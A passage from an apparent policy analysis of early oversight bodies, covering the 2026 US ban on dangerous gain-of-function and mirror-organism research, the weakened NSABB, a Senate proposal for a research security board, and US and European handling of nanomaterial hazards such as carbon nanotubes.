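The policy bans funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which nobody has made yet. Scientists would build them from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and asked that nobody create them. Some of the 38 had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, so their warning resembled the 1974 letter from Paul Berg's committee.

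The danger of mirror bacteria is inferred from theory and from experiments with individual molecules, so there is a possible mechanism but no organism to test. Scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature. The case for acting now is fairly good, because no company or hospital depends on mirror bacteria and few researchers would have to abandon any work. Collingridge's dilemma is at its mildest here, since the possible harm is already clear enough to describe and stopping would disrupt little. But the ban applies only to federal money, so a private or foreign laboratory could continue.

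### The new review body

The policy allows some experiments that might lead to one of the seven outcomes. These fall into a second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government may fund after a new panel confirms that the ban does not cover it.

A university scientist who wants to study how a virus adapts to a new host must decide whether the work could fall into either category and confirm the answer in writing. If it might, a local committee of at least five members helps prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to prevent the experiment from becoming dangerous. The agency sends these to the panel, which should respond within 90 days. The panel makes a recommendation, and the agency decides.

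The penalties are heavier than under earlier policies. Scientists or institutions that break the rules may lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Grant recipients must also acknowledge that compliance affects the government's decision to pay them, which would make it easier to sue them for false claims. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers said their work was not covered. Reviewers could therefore look for research that nobody had referred to them, which addresses a weakness of the 2017 system.

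The policy calls the panel an "independent third-party review body", but the agencies that fund the research must establish it. Its members, who must have no conflicts of interest, will include government officials as well as outside experts. The panel must report on its recommendations each year, and the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) describes it as "public-facing" on its page about the policy.

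Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the panel. As of early December, the government does not appear to have announced its formation or named its members. The government may have formed the panel without publicity, but that would be strange for a public-facing body. The 2025 suspensions continue until agencies have issued their guidance and the review process is in place, so any delay in forming the panel keeps scientists with potentially acceptable projects waiting.

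The policy's deadlines for guidance are also confusing. One part gives agencies 120 days, until 17 November, and another gives them 180 days, until January 2027.

### Supporters and critics

The health department's ASPR says the policy replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with one clear standard, and argues that independent review will restore public trust. Supporters of a ban also argue that the public should not pay for an experiment that could start a pandemic if its benefits are uncertain, and that the burden of proof should fall on the scientist.

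The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) supports strong oversight but objected that the banned categories were too broad. ASM (2026) warned that shutting down this research would make it harder to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead, but he welcomed the attempt to hold foreign laboratories to American standards (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

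Gronvall was harsher than she had been in 2024. She told reporters that the new policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious diseases. Lipsitch thought the possible ways of applying it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

His criticism is the most damaging because he shares the policy's aim. Scientists who cannot tell whether an experiment is legal to fund, and who risk five years without grants if they guess wrong, will probably avoid the whole area, while less careful scientists may read the policy as permitting their work. The government could fix much of this by publishing worked examples and the panel's reasoning, but it would have to do so soon, before people leave the field.

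### Five members and an old charter

The 2026 policy does not mention the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. On 1 September NIH's page for the board listed five voting members out of a possible 25. They were experts in research administration, laboratory safety, biomedical engineering, dangerous infections and immunology. None of the five seems to specialize in law enforcement or intelligence, a strange omission for a board on deliberate misuse, although government departments send non-voting representatives with that background. A majority of the appointed members is a quorum, so three people could legally conduct the board's business.

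The same page still showed the charter filed on 7 April 2024, whose two-year term had expired, and showed no renewal. NIH may have renewed the charter and not updated the page. If it did not renew the charter, the board has been unable to meet lawfully since April 2026. The board would still exist, because an act of Congress requires it. That makes it harder to abolish than the RAC's successor, but a statute cannot make officials appoint members, call a meeting or ask the board a question.

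The board was also partway through a government assignment to study computer models and datasets that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and to suggest how developers might test AI models for this ability and limit their misuse. It last met in November 2024, and its web page lists no report on the subject. The July 2026 policy leaves purely computational research largely outside the ban and requires the White House science office to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments. Unlike the board, a group made up only of agency officials does not have to meet in public.

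According to its charter, the board costs about $191,000 a year, including a fifth of one employee's time. That is less than half the cost of the RAC's successor. With so little staff, the board could hardly have followed developments on its own between requests, even if its charter had allowed it to.

### Proposals for a body that can say no

Gerald Parker, who chaired the board when it wrote its 2023 report, has since argued for a stronger institution. He and four co-authors proposed an independent authority for risks in the life sciences in a Texas A&M University white paper, *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025). The proposal suggests that he found an advisory board inadequate, though a new authority might also appeal to someone who expected to influence it.

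Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill in March 2025 that would go further than the July 2026 policy in one respect. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency. No federal agency could fund high-risk research on dangerous pathogens without its approval. The differences from the existing board are large:

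| | Existing advisory board | Proposed Security Board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to 25, appointed by the health secretary | Nine, appointed by the President |
| Staff | One-fifth of a full-time employee | An executive director and up to 25 others |
| Starting a review | Waits for a request | Agencies must submit high-risk proposals, and it can demand records |
| Effect of its decision | Advice | Binding on the funding agency |
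| Removing a member | No special protection in the charter | Only for specified reasons, such as neglect of duty |

Five of the nine members would be scientists from outside government, two would be national security experts and one would be a biosafety expert. The ninth, the executive director, would also have to be a scientist. Anyone who had worked for the federal government in the previous three years would be ineligible. Applicants would declare under penalty of perjury whether their research was high-risk, and the board would make the final decision on how to interpret the definitions.

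Supporters of the bill want to take the decision away from the agency that pays for the research. *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that final approval should belong to experts with no ties to government agencies and no financial interest in the outcome. The history of the flu papers supports this argument, since NIH funded the experiments, supervised the board that judged the papers and chose when to replace its members.

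But members of a board with a veto would have a strong reason to refuse experiments, because the board would get the blame if an approved experiment went wrong and almost none if a useful one never took place. The bill would also put nine people in charge of definitions that could cover a large amount of ordinary research on flu. A narrow definition would matter more with this board than with the old one, whose advice people could ignore.

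In September 2025, a Senate committee sent the bill to the full Senate without changes. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists other options for Congress, including funding safer ways of studying how viruses evolve and limiting which laboratories may do gain-of-function research. The July 2026 policy states that stopping dangerous research by all American organisations would need further legislation.

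Even the proposed board could block only federal funding. A company that paid for its own experiments would not need the board's approval, just as companies were not covered by the NIH Guidelines in 1976. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must now report risky research they fund from other sources, but laboratories with no federal money do not have to.

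## Nanotechnology: coordination among agencies without a new regulator

The American government spent years worrying about possible hazards from nanotechnology before any harm was demonstrated, but it never gave a new body the job of controlling them. Officials from existing agencies met to share information and plan research, and each agency decided for itself what to regulate. Companies were already selling products by then, so the people at risk included factory workers and customers as well as scientists.

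An engineered nanomaterial is a substance deliberately made with structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Manufacturers put silver nanoparticles in wound dressings and clothing to kill bacteria, and use carbon nanotubes, which are hollow cylinders of carbon, to strengthen plastics. The National Academies' *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology* cites a count of 609 consumer products on the market in April 2008 whose makers said they used nanomaterials. About 60% were health and fitness products, including skin creams.

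### Why small particles might be more toxic

Chemical reactions take place at a particle's surface, and small particles have far more surface for their weight. For solid spheres of diameter *d* and density *ρ*:

**surface area per gram = 6 / (ρ × d)**

A gram of titanium dioxide, a white pigment also used in sunscreen, has a surface area of about 0.6 square metres when its particles are 2.5 micrometres across. When the particles are 25 nanometres across, the same gram has a surface area of about 60 square metres and contains a million times as many particles. A worker who breathes in the same weight of dust may therefore be exposed to a hundred times as much reactive surface if the particles are the smaller size.

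Small particles may also reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot, possibly including the brain. Shape matters too. Some carbon nanotubes are long, stiff fibres. Immune cells in the lung clear dust by swallowing it, but they cannot swallow fibres of this shape, which is part of the reason asbestos is so dangerous.

These mechanisms were plausible from the start, because researchers already knew that asbestos and the finest particles in polluted air harm people. A much more speculative fear, that tiny machines might copy themselves out of control, got more publicity around 2000. Congress asked for a study of it in 2003, but it had little influence on what the agencies did.

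There were also reasons to doubt that nanomaterials posed much danger. Manufacturers often embed them in solid products, loose particles tend to clump together, and people have always breathed nanoparticles from fires and sea spray. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology and Environmental, Health, and Safety* (2011) reports that some scientists blamed contaminants for the damage seen in early animal tests. A German team found that one apparent sign of toxicity was a false positive, caused by nanotubes interfering with the chemicals in the test.

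### A research programme with a safety goal

Staff from several agencies began meeting in November 1996 to compare their plans for nanoscale research. President Clinton turned their proposal into the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in his budget for 2001, and Congress gave eight agencies $464 million for the first year. The initiative existed mainly to promote the technology. Its goals were research, commercial products, education and facilities, and "responsible development", which included safety.

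Congress put part of this into law in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003, which passed the House by 405 votes to 19 and the Senate unanimously. The Act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). It also created a National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, an advisory panel, regular reviews by the National Academies, and a centre to study the technology's social and environmental effects. It gave no one new power to regulate products. The spending authorisations ended with the 2008 fiscal year, and several attempts to renew them failed.

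The NNI has no money of its own. Its "budget" is the sum of what each agency reports spending on nanotechnology.

The Nanotechnology Environmental and Health Implications Working Group was responsible for safety. It began informally in 2003 and received a charter in 2005. Its members came from 18 research and regulatory agencies and from the White House science and budget offices. Officials from the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) co-chaired it. The regulators of workplaces and consumer products also had seats, so the group included nearly every agency with relevant legal powers.

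But the members did not pool those powers. The National Academies found that the group had no authority over the agencies and no budget, so it could not ensure that anyone paid for a particular kind of safety research. If its members agreed that somebody should measure the nanotubes in factory air, for example, they could say so in a report. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies workplace hazards, would then have to find the money in its own budget or persuade the White House and Congress to add some.

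### How much went to safety

The Congressional Research Service compiled the figures for the early years. The figures for 2024 to 2026 come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), and the shares are calculated from its totals.

| Fiscal year | Safety research | Share of NNI total |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $37.7 million | 2.8% |
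| 2007 | $48.3 million | 3.4% |
| 2008 | $67.9 million | 4.4% |
| 2009 (regular budget) | $74.5 million | 4.4% |
| 2010 | $91.6 million | 5.1% |
| 2011 (request) | $116.9 million | 6.6% |
| 2024 | $53.9 million* | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $49.1 million* | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | $15.5 million* | 1.1% |

*"Responsible development", a broader category that also includes ethical and social research.

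Spending on safety rose quickly at first, in dollars and as a share of the total, which suggests that outside criticism had some effect. It has since fallen well below the 2010 level, even before allowing for inflation and the broader category. The NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, both suggested spending 10% of the total on safety. In 2010 that would have been $178 million, nearly twice what was actually spent.

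The early spending figures are rough. The total for 2006 rose from $37.7 million to $67 million when the White House budget office asked agencies in 2007 to count all their safety-related work. However, the Government Accountability Office concluded in 2008 that about 18% of the $37.7 million had gone to projects that were not mainly about safety.

Of the $67 million, the agencies spent $27 million on instruments and measurement methods, and only $1 million on finding out how much nanomaterial people and the environment were exposed to. The President's science advisers had said in 2005 that workplace exposure should come first, but agencies had largely planned their 2006 budgets by then. In 2008, though, the National Science Foundation, which mostly supports basic research proposed by university scientists, still accounted for about half of the estimated safety spending, and NIOSH for about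 a tenth.

### The strategy that lacked a strategy

In February 2008 the working group published a strategy for safety research. It had reduced an earlier list of 75 research needs to 25, compared them with existing projects and named an agency to lead each of five areas. The coordination office then asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the document.

The 2009 review concluded that the document lacked the essential elements of a research strategy: clear goals, a plan for reaching them and a way to measure progress. The reviewers praised the cooperation among agencies, but they called the needs for research on exposure and risk management "poorly defined and incomplete". They also thought the document overstated how much existing work was about safety. They wanted a national strategy with measurable objectives, a timetable, cost estimates and a role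 for companies, consumers and environmental groups.

One would expect this from a group of 18 agencies in which all had to agree and none could tell another what to do, since the easiest document for them to approve was a description of what they were already doing.

The government's response was better than the first document. In 2010 the coordination office appointed a deputy director to coordinate safety research. In 2011, after public consultation, the working group published a new strategy with 26 research needs divided into 120 smaller ones. But the new coordinator could not reallocate funds either. In 2012 another National Research Council committee argued that the NNI's duties conflicted because it both promoted nanotechnology and looked for its dangers. The committee wanted separate management and budgets for the two, and about $120 million a year for safety research over the next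 five years.

In 2007, Clayton Teague, who directed the coordination office, argued against a central authority before Congress. He said that no single office would know as much as 20 agencies, and that a central office would separate safety research from the laboratories with expertise in the materials. He also expected the other agencies to stop paying for safety work once a central office was responsible for it. Andrew Maynard, the chief science adviser at the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, replied that he wanted a leader who could make sure that money reached the agencies that needed it, not one office that did everything.

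Maynard's argument was stronger. Teague reasonably worried that agencies would withdraw, but that is an objection to moving all the research into one office, which Maynard had not proposed. A modest fund for the working group to distribute would have paid for the exposure studies that nobody had chosen to fund, without changing the agencies' own programmes.

### Davies's law and his new department

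J. Clarence Davies, a former assistant administrator of the EPA who advised the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, thought the problem went beyond research. He argued that existing laws suffered from weak legal authority, a severe lack of resources, or both. He first proposed a new law requiring manufacturers to submit a "sustainability plan" showing that their products would not present an unacceptable risk. This would have moved the burden of proof from the government to the company.

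In a later report, *Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology*, he went much further. He argued that the agencies responsible for health and the environment had been eroding since 1980 and could no longer perform even their basic functions. He proposed a Department of Environmental and Consumer Protection that would absorb six existing agencies, including the EPA and the regulators of workplaces and consumer products. The department would be mainly a scientific agency but would also regulate, and it would have new units to forecast technologies, assess risks and monitor the public's health.

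Congress enacted neither proposal. The President's science advisers thought existing legal powers were adequate. Sean Murdock of the NanoBusiness Alliance agreed that the apparatus was "largely in place", but said it lacked data and money. Some investors complained more about uncertainty than strictness, because they did not want to build a business under rules that might change.

Davies's law would have required companies to prove their products safe, but in 2006 the National Research Council found that nobody could yet rigorously assess the risk of engineered nanomaterials, because the methods did not exist. Companies could not honestly have provided that proof, so regulators would have had to block most products or accept weak evidence. The law would have worked better if it had begun by requiring companies to report what they made and who handled it, which they already knew or could find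 out. The proposed department was meant to fix American regulation as a whole, and Congress was unlikely to merge six agencies because of a hazard that had not clearly hurt anyone.

### What the regulators did with the laws they had

The EPA's main tool was the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers most industrial chemicals. It requires a company to notify the agency at least 90 days before making a new chemical. In January 2008 the EPA decided that a nanoscale version of a listed chemical was not new if it had the same molecular identity. Because titanium dioxide was already listed, a company could start making it at the nanoscale without notice. The decision followed the usual reading of the statute but did not take into account particle size, which was the reason for the concern.

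That same month the EPA started a voluntary programme to fill the gap. Under the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, companies could send the agency what they already knew about their materials or help develop new test data. By December 2008, 29 companies and trade associations had sent information on 123 materials, but only four companies had agreed to help develop test data.

In its January 2009 interim report, the EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market, and concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily. The programme ended that December. Participation was understandably low, since a company that volunteered a worrying result might invite regulation while its competitors kept quiet. Britain had tried a similar scheme from 2006 to 2008 and received about a dozen submissions.

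The agency did more with chemicals it considered new. By the middle of the next decade it had reviewed more than 160 notices for nanoscale materials. It often allowed production only on conditions, such as protective equipment for workers, limits on releases into water, or further tests.

In January 2017, nearly eight years after the interim report, the EPA made reporting compulsory. Companies that made or processed certain nanoscale materials had to file a one-time report on how much they produced, how they used the materials, how workers might be exposed and what they knew about health effects. Existing producers had until August 2018, and new ones generally had to report 135 days before they started. The rule exempted small companies and required no new tests, so the EPA could learn only what companies already knew.

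Pesticide law gave the EPA more power, because companies need approval before selling products that claim to kill microbes. In 2011 the agency conditionally approved a nanosilver treatment for textiles. Under its own rule, a safety margin of 1,000 or less was a cause for concern, and it had calculated a margin of exactly 1,000 for toddlers who chewed some of the treated cloth. A federal appeals court struck down that part of the approval in 2013. The existing law worked well here because the company had to seek approval first, the EPA had to publish its reasoning, and an environmental group could challenge that reasoning in court.

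In June 2014 the FDA issued nonbinding guidance advising companies to consider whether a product contained material engineered to be between 1 and 100 nanometres, or material up to 1,000 nanometres that behaved differently because of its size. The guidance mattered most for drugs, which the agency must approve before sale. Cosmetics need no such approval, apart from most of their colourings, so a company could sell a face cream containing a nanomaterial without giving the agency its safety data.

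In workplaces, NIOSH recommends exposure limits and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets binding ones. OSHA has never set a limit specifically for a nanomaterial. Its old limits for ordinary dusts still apply:

| Material | NIOSH's recommended limit, with year | OSHA's binding limit for the ordinary form |
|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide nanoparticles | 300 micrograms per cubic metre of air (2011) | 15,000 |
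| Carbon nanotubes and nanofibres | 1 (2013) | 5,000, if treated as graphite |
| Silver nanoparticles | 0.9 (2021) | 10 |

An employer could have nanotubes in the air at thousands of times NIOSH's recommended level without breaking a numerical limit, although the comparison is approximate because NIOSH and OSHA measure dust slightly differently. OSHA can still enforce employers' general duty to prevent recognised serious hazards, but it then has to prove its case against each employer.

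### Carbon nanotubes from mice to factories

Carbon nanotubes are the best-studied example of how this system dealt with a warning. By 2003 researchers had reported lung damage in mice that had nanotubes put into their windpipes. Two papers in 2008 suggested that nanotubes might act like asbestos, which causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen.

In February 2008 Atsuya Takagi and colleagues in Tokyo reported injecting multi-walled nanotubes, which consist of several cylinders one inside another, into the abdomens of mice that lacked one copy of a tumour-suppressing gene. Mesothelioma developed in 14 of 16 mice given nanotubes and 14 of 18 given asbestos, but in none given buckyballs, which are hollow spheres of carbon. Each mouse received 3 milligrams, equivalent by body weight to about 8 grams for an adult human, so critics reasonably doubted that the results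 were very relevant to workplace air. In 2012 the same group also reported mesothelioma at much smaller doses.

In May 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues in Edinburgh published a more informative experiment. They injected ordinary mice with 50 micrograms of long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, or asbestos. Within a week the long nanotubes had caused inflammation and scar-like lesions similar to those from long asbestos fibres, while the short and tangled ones had not. The study was too brief to show cancer, and because the nanotubes were injected, it did not test whether inhaled ones would reach the same tissue. But it identified a feature that manufacturers could change, since a company that needed nanotubes might be able to use short or tangled ones.

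The EPA acted fairly quickly and didn't need a new statute or a new agency to do so. In October 2008 it announced that carbon nanotubes might be new chemicals and that producers might have to notify the agency. It required some manufacturers to protect their workers and test the material on rats, and in September 2010 it extended precautions to other companies that wanted to make two of these nanotubes.

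NIOSH proposed a limit of 7 micrograms per cubic metre in 2010 and lowered it to 1 in the final version of April 2013. It chose 1 because that was the lowest amount its method could reliably measure. It did not consider that level safe. From animal data, it estimated that between 0.5% and 16% of workers exposed to 1 microgram for a working lifetime might develop early, mild lung changes.

Later studies partly confirmed the original fear. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified MWCNT-7, a type of multi-walled nanotube, as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but found too little evidence to classify the other types. In 2016 Japanese scientists reported a study in which rats inhaled MWCNT-7 for two years. Lung cancers increased in males at 200 micrograms per cubic metre and in both sexes at 2,000, but the rats did not develop mesothelioma of the lining of the lungs. The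 lower level is 200 times NIOSH's recommended limit. The National Science and Technology Council reported in April 2026 that government toxicologists had not finished analysing their own long-term cancer studies of multi-walled nanotubes.

The existing agencies imposed binding conditions on some producers of this material about two years after a laboratory warning, and recommended a workplace limit five years after it. That pace was respectable, but the weakness is that no binding national limit followed.

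### Europe's labels and registers

The European Union also declined to create a nanotechnology regulator, but it wrote nanomaterials into its existing laws. Since July 2013, cosmetics sold there have had to mark such ingredients with the word "nano" on the label, and companies must notify the authorities before selling many cosmetics that contain them. France has required companies to declare nanomaterials in quantities of 100 grams or more every year since 2013. Since January 2020, companies registering a chemical under the EU's general chemicals law have had to provide separate information on its nanoscale forms.

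Under these rules, a French official can look up who makes a material and roughly how much, which an American official could not do in 2010. This access alone does not show that European consumers are safer. Europe also acts on weaker evidence. In 2022 it banned the food colouring titanium dioxide, which consists partly of nanoparticles, because its scientists could no longer rule out damage to DNA. American rules at the time allowed the colouring to make up to 1% of a food's weight.

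### Did existing law suffice?

Two decades of commercial use have produced no nanotechnology disaster, and one could conclude that the existing laws were good enough. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Environmental, Health, and Safety Research Strategy* (2024) gives some direct evidence for this. NIOSH has tested its methods at more than 140 factories and research sites, and surveys indicate that manufacturers of carbon nanomaterials use ventilation, protective equipment and other controls. Studies of plastics containing multi-walled nanotubes found that few loose nanotubes escape. The strategy credits this work with "dispelling initial concerns".

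The working group wrote that strategy, so it was partly assessing its own work. The strategy also contains evidence for the opposite view. In it, the group acknowledges major gaps in knowledge about exposure from newer uses, including farm products, coatings and electronics, and says scientists still lack tools for systematically measuring nanomaterials in the bodies of exposed workers and consumers. If nobody measured most people's exposure, the absence of known victims is weak evidence that the materials are safe.

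Two reports describe harm to people who worked with nanoparticles. In 2014 doctors described an American chemist who developed a nickel allergy, with a congested nose and skin reactions to jewellery, after handling nickel nanoparticle powder on an open bench. The case is convincing, but it involves one person and an already familiar allergy. In 2009 a Chinese team reported that seven women had suffered serious lung damage, and two had died, after spraying a paste containing nanoparticles in a badly ventilated workshop. The team found nanoparticles in the women's lungs, but this does not demonstrate that nanoparticles caused the damage, because nobody had measured the women's exposure and other chemicals in the fumes may have been responsible.

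The best evidence on nanotube workers in the United States comes from a NIOSH study of 108 people at 12 sites, published in 2018. Workers with higher exposure tended to have more signs of inflammation and early scarring in their blood and sputum. These are warning signs that may never lead to disease. The study examined people at one point in time, so it could not show what would happen to them later.

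A serious illness could easily go undetected in a group this small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease normally strikes one person in 10,000 each year and nanotubes make it five times as common. Among 108 workers followed for ten years, we would expect about half a case, with a 60% chance of seeing none. Asbestos cancers often take 30 years or more to appear. Many nanotube workers started after 2005, so if nanotubes caused a similar cancer, most cases would not have appeared yet.

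The optimistic view is therefore fairly well supported for nanotubes sealed inside plastics and for the factories that let NIOSH in, though those factories may be more careful than average, since their owners chose to cooperate. For most other materials, the pessimistic view is closer to the truth. Existing law worked best where companies had to approach a regulator before selling a product, as with drugs and new chemicals, and poorly where the regulator had to find the product and then show that it was dangerous. Coordination could not correct this because the working group had no power to demand information from companies.

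### The initiative in 2025 and 2026

The NNI still exists, but its future is uncertain. In August 2023 the President's science advisers recommended that Congress end the 2003 Act or substantially revise it. The White House's *PCAST Releases Report Outlining Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023) presented this as a sign of success, since nanotechnology had become a mature part of many fields. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* (2025) recommended that Congress keep the Act but rewrite it around laboratories, equipment and skilled staff, and rename the programme the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure. None of the review's highest-priority recommendations concerns safety research.

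The maturity of nanotechnology is a good reason to stop promoting it as a separate field, but not to stop studying its health effects. More people handle a mature technology than a new one, and diseases that develop slowly have had more time to appear.

The President's 2026 budget requested $1.45 billion for the NNI, about a third less than in 2025. It would have cut funding for "responsible development" by more than two-thirds. NIOSH, which had spent $10.5 million on this work in 2024, would have received nothing. Congress decides what agencies get, but the request shows how easily safety work can disappear when it depends on each agency's separate decisions.

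Agencies are now using methods developed for engineered nanomaterials to study particles that nobody made on purpose, such as plastic fragments in human tissue, wildfire smoke and fumes from 3D printers. This work is a benefit of the earlier spending and may matter more for public health than the original subject, but the shrinking safety budget has to cover both.

The coordination office was still operating in April 2026. It was supporting the health working group, running joint research networks with Europe and helping to coordinate government research on computer chips. The initiative's official roster listed a director and deputy director of the office in December 2024 but neither post in April 2026, though the posts may not have been vacant. The National Science and Technology Council said then that the NNI was still considering the National Academies' recommendations.

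## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The nanotechnology working group had the least power, but all the bodies depended on someone else's authority. NASA has two columns in the table because the Apollo quarantine committee and the planetary protection office had different powers and fates.

| | RAC | Apollo quarantine committee | Planetary protection office | NSABB | Nanotechnology working group |
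|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the start | Plausible mechanism for drug resistance; speculation about tumour viruses | Speculation | Plausible that spacecraft carry microbes; speculation that they would grow | Plausible mechanism, from mousepox | Plausible mechanism, from asbestos and fine dust |
| Legal basis | NIH charter, 1974 | Agreement among agencies, 1967 | NASA policy, 1963; treaty, 1967 | Department charter, 2004; statute, 2022 | Interagency charter, 2005 |
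| Strongest power | Advice that NIH enforced through its grants | Refusing to certify the laboratory | Requirements for NASA missions, with no personal veto | Advice on request | Publishing a joint research plan |
| Who was outside its reach | Companies that paid for their own research | The people who designed the capsule and set the launch date | Companies, once they had launched | Researchers whose work nobody referred to it | Companies, and the agencies that held the budgets |
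| What it changed | Researchers dropped experiments and built safer laboratories | NASA built a laboratory and isolated crews, but did not contain the dust | NASA baked the Viking landers and restricted where Curiosity could land | Journals delayed two papers; the government began reviewing some research before funding it | Agencies compared plans and may have spent more on safety |
| Status in 2026 | Successor exists on paper but seems to have stopped work | Crew quarantine ended in 1971 | Operating, with its rules under revision | Required by law; five voting members and no listed meeting since 2024 | Part of an initiative that still operates, with a much smaller safety budget requested |

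None of these bodies could stop a private company from doing something dangerous with its own money. This is the most consistent feature of the table, and it held for both microbes and carbon fibres.

The table does not show governments giving more power to bodies that face better-supported hazards. The Apollo committee had the weakest evidence but some of the strongest legal powers behind it, because its members came from agencies that already controlled disease, pests and soil. The nanotechnology group could not issue orders, even though it was dealing with fibres that resembled a material known to kill. The most likely explanation is the difference in who would have had to obey. A lunar quarantine constrained one government agency, whereas rules on nanomaterials would have constrained hundreds of products that companies were already selling.

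### Does early oversight slow a field?

The dispute over gain-of-function research is the best support for this claim. The government withheld money from at least some of these experiments from October 2014 to December 2017, and has done so again since mid-2025. These periods total about four and a half of the past twelve years, not counting the year in which flu researchers stopped voluntarily.

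The White House ordered both halts, however, and the NSABB's 2016 advice helped to end the first. Similarly, scientists had already agreed to defer the most worrying recombinant DNA experiments before NIH chartered the RAC, and the interim rules the committee adopted in February 1975 let most of the work resume. In both cases fear stopped the work, and the oversight body worked out the terms for resuming it. Researchers might have restarted sooner without an oversight body, but the moratorium in Cambridge suggests that local politicians would soon have intervened.

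Recombinant DNA is also the clearest case against the claim. It began under the strictest rules of any science in the table, and within a decade thousands of laboratories were using it. Nanotechnology grew quickly too, but its growth is weak evidence either way because the working group imposed nothing that could have slowed it.

Much of the avoidable delay came from officials who changed or wrote rules late. NIH took eighteen months to relax its Guidelines after specialists agreed that the standard bacterium was harmless, and the 2026 policy on pathogen research came out more than ten months late. How often officials plan to revisit a rule therefore matters a good deal. By 1979 NIH was amending its Guidelines about every three months, while the U.S. government has promised to review its 2026 ban at least every four years.

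Early oversight slowed particular experiments, sometimes for years, but there is no good evidence in these cases that it held back a whole field for long.

### When advice was enough

The RAC's experience in the 1970s supports the view that an oversight body can work without legal power. It only made recommendations, but NIH, which funded much of the research, adopted them. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, reported that most industries had decided to comply voluntarily, even though they were outside the grant system.

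Companies cooperated less with voluntary oversight of nanotechnology than of recombinant DNA. The Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to report their nanomaterials voluntarily, and estimated that they left out about 90% of those on the market. They probably had less to gain from reporting to the agency than from submitting plans to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which could give them federal approval at a time when towns were debating whether to allow the research.

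Advisory bodies also depend on being asked for advice. The NSABB, for example, has had long gaps between meetings. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is an example from outside these cases. Abrams cites research showing that it consulted its advisory committees on 55% of new drug approvals in 2010 and on only 6% in 2021.

The GAO, the federal auditor, has a more encouraging record. It cannot compel departments to act, but by December 2025 they had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations it had made over a decade on the safety and security of pathogen research. The nine outstanding recommendations include requests for more openness about risk reviews and for a single assessor of high-containment laboratories. Departments seem to accept advice about procedure more readily than advice that would expose their decisions or put another evaluator above them. The GAO also has an advantage over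 most advisory committees because it keeps a public count of the recommendations departments have not acted on and reports it to Congress.

Advice from bodies without legal power therefore worked only when someone with power wanted to use it, or when following it brought a benefit. Legal power did not guarantee effective oversight either. Some agencies on the Apollo committee claimed the authority to keep the astronauts out of the country, but still let NASA open the capsule in the Pacific.

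### Bodies inside the agency that promotes the technology

Most of the cases in the table appear to support the claim that oversight bodies created before harm was demonstrated are weak. NIH, which funded the bird flu experiments, also managed the NSABB and dismissed nearly half its members at once. For about 25 years, the planetary protection officer worked for the part of NASA whose missions the officer was supposed to check. The nanotechnology group belonged to an initiative that existed mainly to promote nanotechnology.

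The RAC is the exception, because its early strength came from being inside NIH, which funded the experiments and could stop funding them. An independent committee in 1974 would have had no grants to withhold, and in 1977 Congress could not agree on a law to give anyone else the job.

The cases are also a poor test of this claim because they hardly vary. Four of the five bodies sat inside an agency or programme that promoted the technology, and about half the members of the fifth came from NASA. Nearly all had weak formal powers too, so it is hard to tell whether they struggled because of their placement or their limited powers. The Apollo committee had an outside chairman and several outside agencies, and it still lost the argument over the capsule.

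The FDA, which took over the approval of gene therapy trials, comes closest to being an independent overseer. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) proposed the transfer because the FDA "holds statutory authority" for such approvals. Unlike the RAC, the FDA could halt trials by companies that took no federal money, but it failed to stop the trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger.

An oversight body inside an agency that promotes the research it oversees is only as strong as the agency's current leaders want it to be. In 1980 and 1981, when several prominent scientists wanted to abolish the RAC, the NIH director defended it. In 1996 a different director proposed abolishing it himself. The Senate bill for a Life Sciences Research Security Board is meant to avoid this problem by making the board independent and giving it a veto over federal grants. None of the historical bodies had both features,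 so these cases provide no evidence of how well the combination would work.

### Do early bodies relax or close when the evidence allows?

This claim combines two questions, because a government can relax its rules and keep the body, or close the body and keep the rules.

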